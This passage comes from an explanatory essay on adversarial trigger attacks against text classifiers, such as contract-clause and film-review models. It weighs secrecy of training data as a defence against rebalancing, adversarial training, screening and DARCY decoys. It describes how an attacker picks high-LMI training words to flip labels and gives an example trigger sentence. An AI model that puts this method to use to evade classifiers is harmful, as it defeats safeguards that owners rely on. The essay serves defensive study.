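4. Therefore, the owner should guard the training data as a security asset, much like a password.

### How well the argument holds up

Knowing the training data helps an attacker on some tasks. Eight words chosen by counting words in the training data made the contract detector miss about a quarter of the unfair clauses it normally catches, and one word chosen this way harmed an SNLI model almost as much as a trigger found by gradient search. On film reviews, however, frequent training words worked only slightly better than words people had guessed.

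The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attackers have no good substitute for the training data, and Ge and colleagues' results count against it. An attacker with none of the victim's training images succeeded about 4 points less often on CIFAR-10, and 24 points less often on CIFAR-100, than an attacker with all of them. Some of that gap may come from having fewer images overall. Researchers have yet to run the same comparison on text, but spammers managed with public newswire in place of a filter's training mail. An attacker who has a model's weights can usually find triggers without any of its training data.

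Whether an owner can keep training data secret depends on where the data came from. Online platforms publish their terms of service, so the owner of a contract detector can hide only which contracts were chosen and how they were labeled. If the owner used a public dataset, an attacker only has to learn or guess which one. Ge and colleagues list this among their attack scenarios, along with accidental leaks from badly stored files. A published model can also reveal part of its training vocabulary.

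Secrecy should work better for a bank that trains a fraud classifier on its investigators' internal notes, because outsiders would have nothing similar to study.

### Training data compared with a secret key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Engineers who follow this principle keep only a short key secret and assume that attackers know the whole design. By that standard, a classifier that is safe only while nobody has read its training data is badly designed.

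Training data can't serve as the secret key, because a leaked training set can't be replaced the way a leaked key can. A new key takes seconds to generate, and because keys are random, the old one can't be used to predict it. In new contracts, however, "payment" and "information" would mostly be associated with fair clauses again. Retraining on new data would break accidental associations, such as the one with "berlin", but words of that kind barely affected the detector.

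Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system shouldn't depend on secrecy, but it can still have some. Many owners must protect their data anyway because the records describe real people, so they get the extra security without extra work. Secrecy also stops the least determined attackers, who would count words in a file they could download but wouldn't collect and label hundreds of texts themselves. But an owner who relies on secrecy may not test how easily the classifier fails.

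### What secrecy costs

The word counts that help an attacker also help researchers find flaws. Gururangan and colleagues had access to the SNLI corpus, so they could show that its labels were partly predictable from the hypotheses alone. Xu and colleagues needed the public CLAUDETTE collection to train their detector and to find the words that fooled it. If the collection had been confidential, outsiders could not have run that experiment or checked its results.

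Public data also let researchers compare classifiers. They need to test two classifiers on the same clauses to tell which is better, and also train both on the same data to tell whether the difference comes from the design. If every company kept its data private, each could report a high score that nobody else could reproduce.

Secrecy also hinders outside audits. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, write that when developers of large models hide their training data, copyright holders can't verify that companies respected their preferences, privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model learned from sensitive records, and researchers can't study what went into the model. They say that developers used to be more open and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Neither motive concerns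 triggers, so a company that cites security as its reason should be able to name the attack that disclosure would make easier.

An owner can also show the data to auditors in confidence. This allows some outside scrutiny, but the public has to trust the auditors, and other researchers still can't reproduce the work.

### What the EU makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires both public and confidential disclosure from providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August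 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The owner of a detector that only sorts contract clauses would ordinarily have no such duty. A company that modifies a general-purpose model may have one, but only if the changes make it the provider of the resulting model. It then has to summarize only the data it used for the modification.

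The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much detail the public gets:

- Providers must name large public datasets.
- For text and other content collected from the web, they must list the domains in the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- For private datasets that they obtained from third parties without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, a general description is enough unless the public already knows about the dataset.
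- They give the amount of training data for each type of content, such as text or images, by choosing one of three very broad ranges.

Providers don't have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission says these limits are meant to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

Such a summary would give a word-counting attacker very little. The attack requires labelled texts, and a list of web domains provides neither the texts nor the labels. At most, an attacker could use the list to decide where to collect similar text. The main exception is a public dataset that already has labels. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, so it could confirm that a provider used a particular labelled dataset, which an attacker could then download to count its words. Ge and colleagues want owners to withhold this kind of information.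 But developers tend to use the same well-known datasets, so an attacker could often guess which one was used, and could try words from several.

Blankvoort and colleagues found few summaries when they looked in March 2026. They reviewed five, mostly from open-source developers, and judged four adequate. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

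### Attacking your own classifier first

A data-only attack costs almost nothing, so an owner can try it before releasing a classifier:

1. Rank the training words by LMI for each label.
2. Insert the top one, three and eight words into test texts that have a different label, at the beginning, middle and end.
3. Do the same with words that are equally common but not tied to the label, and with high-LMI words from someone else's labelled texts.
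4. Repeat the test on several copies of the classifier from separate training runs.

The words from another collection show the owner whether hiding the training set is worth the trouble.

Xu and colleagues in effect ran the first two steps for a string of eight words and found a loss of about 20 points. With a test of this size, the owner couldn't reliably tell a loss of 2 or 3 points from chance, because the standard error is 2 points when there are about 405 unfair test clauses and the detector catches 80% of them.

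Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, tested a more thorough kind of self-attack to compare with their own defence. The owner runs the gradient search on the classifier several times, then trains a second network, a detector, to recognize texts that contain the triggers it found. To make detection harder, the attacker skipped the search's 20 best candidates at each step. With BERT as the classifier, the detector still caught 82% to 95% of the attacked texts across datasets. With an older recurrent network trained on the SST film reviews, it caught only 36%. Le and colleagues suggest that SST contains so many artifacts that a few self-attacks don't find them all. Counting has the same limitation, because a classifier that withstands the top eight words may still fail on others further down the list.

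Finding a weakness also doesn't remove it. An owner can hardly ban words like "payment" and "information" from contracts.

### Screening what comes in

An owner who can't ban words could try to catch odd combinations of them. A language model that scores fluency would probably flag "May information payment must provide person" because it is so unlike normal English. Arockiaraj and colleagues say simple checks can easily detect ungrammatical triggers.

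A fluency check wouldn't stop an attacker from trying LMI words, because they are ordinary words that could fit into a normal phrase. For example, "Please provide payment information, and we may terminate your account at any time" contains four of the eight LMI words from the contract study. It reads like a real contract, and the part about termination is still unfair. Four words may not be enough to change the label, and Xu and colleagues tested only the full string of eight.

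Other kinds of screening have done poorly against triggers found by calculation. Le and colleagues tested a tool that looks for misspellings and other altered words, and it performed only slightly better than chance. Ge and colleagues tried STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence stays unusually high. STRIP missed more than 98% of the images with CleanSheet triggers. It was designed for planted triggers, which often make a model behave strangely. A CleanSheet trigger consists of features the model is supposed to respond to, so STRIP has less to detect.

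Repairing the model as if someone had poisoned it also has little effect. After Ge and colleagues fine-tuned eight CIFAR-100 models on a tenth of their original, clean training data, the triggers still succeeded on 65% to 96% of images. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a link that an attacker planted, but these models had learned the link from the clean data itself.

### Changing the data

An owner can also weaken the association between a word and a label by changing the training set. In the invented corpus of 10,000 clauses, "information" is in 970 of the 9,000 fair clauses (10.8%) but only 30 of the 1,000 unfair ones (3%). The owner could delete 722 of the fair clauses that contain the word, which would leave it in 3% of both classes, or add 87 unfair clauses that contain it, which would leave it in 10.8% of both. Either change would lead a naive Bayes filter to give "information"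 a weight of almost zero.

The extra clauses can be counterfactual examples, which change an existing text just enough to change its correct label. "You must provide payment information before we ship your order" is fair. "You must provide payment information, and we may change these terms at any time" counts as unfair in CLAUDETTE, like any clause that lets a company change its terms. Both sentences contain "must", "provide", "payment" and "information", so adding the second weakens the association between all four words and the fair label. A model trained on both has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

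Rebalancing the training set is the defence here aimed most directly at an attacker who has only data, and it should work whether or not the data leak. An attacker who counts words in the rebalanced set won't find "information" near the top. The word will still rank there in other contracts, but it should have less effect on this classifier. A neural network's predictions follow word counts only roughly, so the effect might shrink rather than disappear. Xu and colleagues did not repeat their attack on rebalanced data, so there is no figure for contracts.

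The closest evidence comes from training on difficult examples. Arockiaraj and colleagues summarize a 2019 experiment that further trained models for inference and question answering on some examples from tests designed to defeat them. The models improved greatly on tests based on negation and word overlap, but little on spelling errors and pairs of very different length. They did better on numerical reasoning but became less accurate on the original data. Extra examples can apparently correct some weaknesses, but an owner can't assume they will correct a particular one.

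Rebalancing has other limits. Deleting examples can turn a word into a sign of a different label, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out for "no". If clauses about payment really tend to be fair, evening out the counts removes a useful clue. New examples take expert time. After the owner has dealt with eight words, the attacker can move on to the next eight. Rebalancing the labelled clauses also won't affect words like "testify", whose influence on the contract detector probably came from LEGAL-BERT's pretraining.

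### Training on texts with triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried adversarial training on a classifier for SST film reviews. They searched for triggers that made it label negative reviews as positive, put those triggers in front of training reviews, retrained the classifier and searched for new triggers. They repeated this 100 times, which took about two hours.

| Reviews used for further training | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
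|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Training only on reviews with triggers worked best and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews, but the classifier still got more than half of the attacked reviews wrong. In the defence experiment, accuracy under attack started at 3%. The paper's abstract gives 12%, but that figure matches a different trigger from another of its experiments. Arockiaraj and colleagues also saw large swings from one round to the next, so another run could end with quite different numbers.

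The triggers were always at the front of the review, in both training and testing. The classifier may partly have learned to give less weight to the first few words. If so, an attacker could get around the defence by putting the trigger in the middle. The contract detector was vulnerable to strings at the beginning, middle and end.

Arockiaraj and colleagues tested the defence only on triggers that a gradient search had found. An owner worried about data-only attacks could instead insert high-LMI words at random places in texts with the opposite label. In the invented corpus, adding "information" to copies of 87 unfair clauses would change its counts as much as writing 87 new ones that contain the word. Adding the word to copies would take much less work, but the model would learn from clumsy sentences and might still fail on fluent ones.

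Ge and colleagues tested CleanSheet, an attack on image classifiers, on seven CIFAR-100 models that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to an image's pixels. The attacker had the data but not the model. The attack succeeded on 6% to 34% of images, compared with an average of 97.5% for ordinary models. Denying the attacker the victim's images reduced the success rate by only 24 percentage points, which weakens the claim that secrecy is the most effective defence.

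The seven protected models were generally less accurate, classifying 57% to 69% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 68% to 79% for the 18 ordinary models. The most accurate of the seven had learned from extra images. It scored 8 percentage points higher than a model of the same design without them, but CleanSheet also succeeded about twice as often against it. Ge and colleagues mention another drawback, which is that the protection requires a lot of computation.

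CleanSheet may also do better against these models than in the reported results. Ge and colleagues describe building triggers on ordinary surrogates, but an attacker who expected a hardened victim could train hardened surrogates as well. Owners whose images are private have a further reason for caution, because there is evidence that adversarial training can make a model reveal more about its training images.

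### Decoys for an attacker's search

Le and colleagues' own defence, DARCY, borrows the idea of a honeypot, a fake target that security teams set up to attract intruders. The owner of a film-review classifier might choose "queen gambit" as a decoy to guard the label "positive". The method then has three steps:

1. Add the decoy to copies of some negative reviews, label the copies positive, and train the classifier on them together with the ordinary reviews.
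2. Train a detector to tell texts with decoys from ordinary ones, using the output of the classifier's last layer.
3. Run the detector on every text that comes in.

The owner deliberately plants a trigger, as a poisoner would. A gradient search for words that make the classifier output "positive" then tends to find this decoy or words with a similar effect. Because the detector doesn't compare the words themselves, it can also catch triggers that only resemble the decoy. In the simplest test, DARCY caught up to 99% of attacked texts, usually with false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary ones. The classifier's F1 on ordinary texts stayed within about one point of its original value.

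The table shows how many attacked texts the detectors caught when the attacker skipped the search's 20 best candidates at each step. The classifier was BERT. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0.1% of ordinary texts for AG-News to about 6% for the subjectivity data, and was almost the same for all three detectors on each dataset.

| Dataset | One decoy per label | Five decoys per label | Detector trained by self-attack |
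|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 51% | 85% | 95% |
| Subjectivity (opinion or fact) | 41% | 100% | 94% |
| SST film reviews | 2% | 89% | 83% |
| AG-News | 41% | 94% | 84% |

A single decoy is not enough. Five decoys beat the self-attack on three of the four datasets, though the self-attack is simpler and doesn't require planting anything in the classifier.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 texts contain a trigger. A detector that catches 90% of them and flags 2% of the rest would raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so someone would have to check about 20 texts for each real attack.

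Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the decoys and built their own copy of the detector to avoid them. The real detector caught almost none of these attackers' triggers with one decoy per label, but over 98% with ten or more. Attackers who had the real detector could get triggers past it much more often, and adding decoys did not solve this. DARCY therefore also depends on a secret, but this secret is more like a key than the training data are, because the owner can choose new decoys and retrain after a leak. Finding five decoys per label for the Movie Reviews data took about 14 seconds, excluding training.

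DARCY would probably miss an attacker who only counts words, although Le and colleagues didn't test this. Such an attacker never searches the classifier for triggers, so they wouldn't be drawn to the decoys. The detector would also probably classify an unfair clause with "payment" and "information" added as an ordinary fair clause. DARCY should also miss triggers built on surrogates that the attacker trained on a leaked copy of the original data, because that copy contains no decoys. Le and colleagues did test surrogates made by copying a victim's behaviour. The decoys carried over to some extent on three of the four datasets, so DARCY may catch some attackers who learn from the classifier's answers.

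The result might be different if the leaked file included the decoy examples. Suppose the owner of the invented corpus copies 100 of the 1,000 unfair clauses, adds the decoy word "gambit" to the copies and labels them fair. The decoy then occurs only in fair clauses and ties for first place by PMI. Its LMI is only 0.0010, compared with 0.0071 for "information", so an attacker who uses LMI would probably pass over it. If the owner copies all 1,000 unfair clauses, the decoy's LMI rises to 0.0087, above the 0.0060 for "information". The attacker would then probably include the decoy in the string, and its appearance in a contract would suggest that someone had the file. A cautious attacker might still notice that "gambit" is an odd word in a thousand contract clauses and leave it out.
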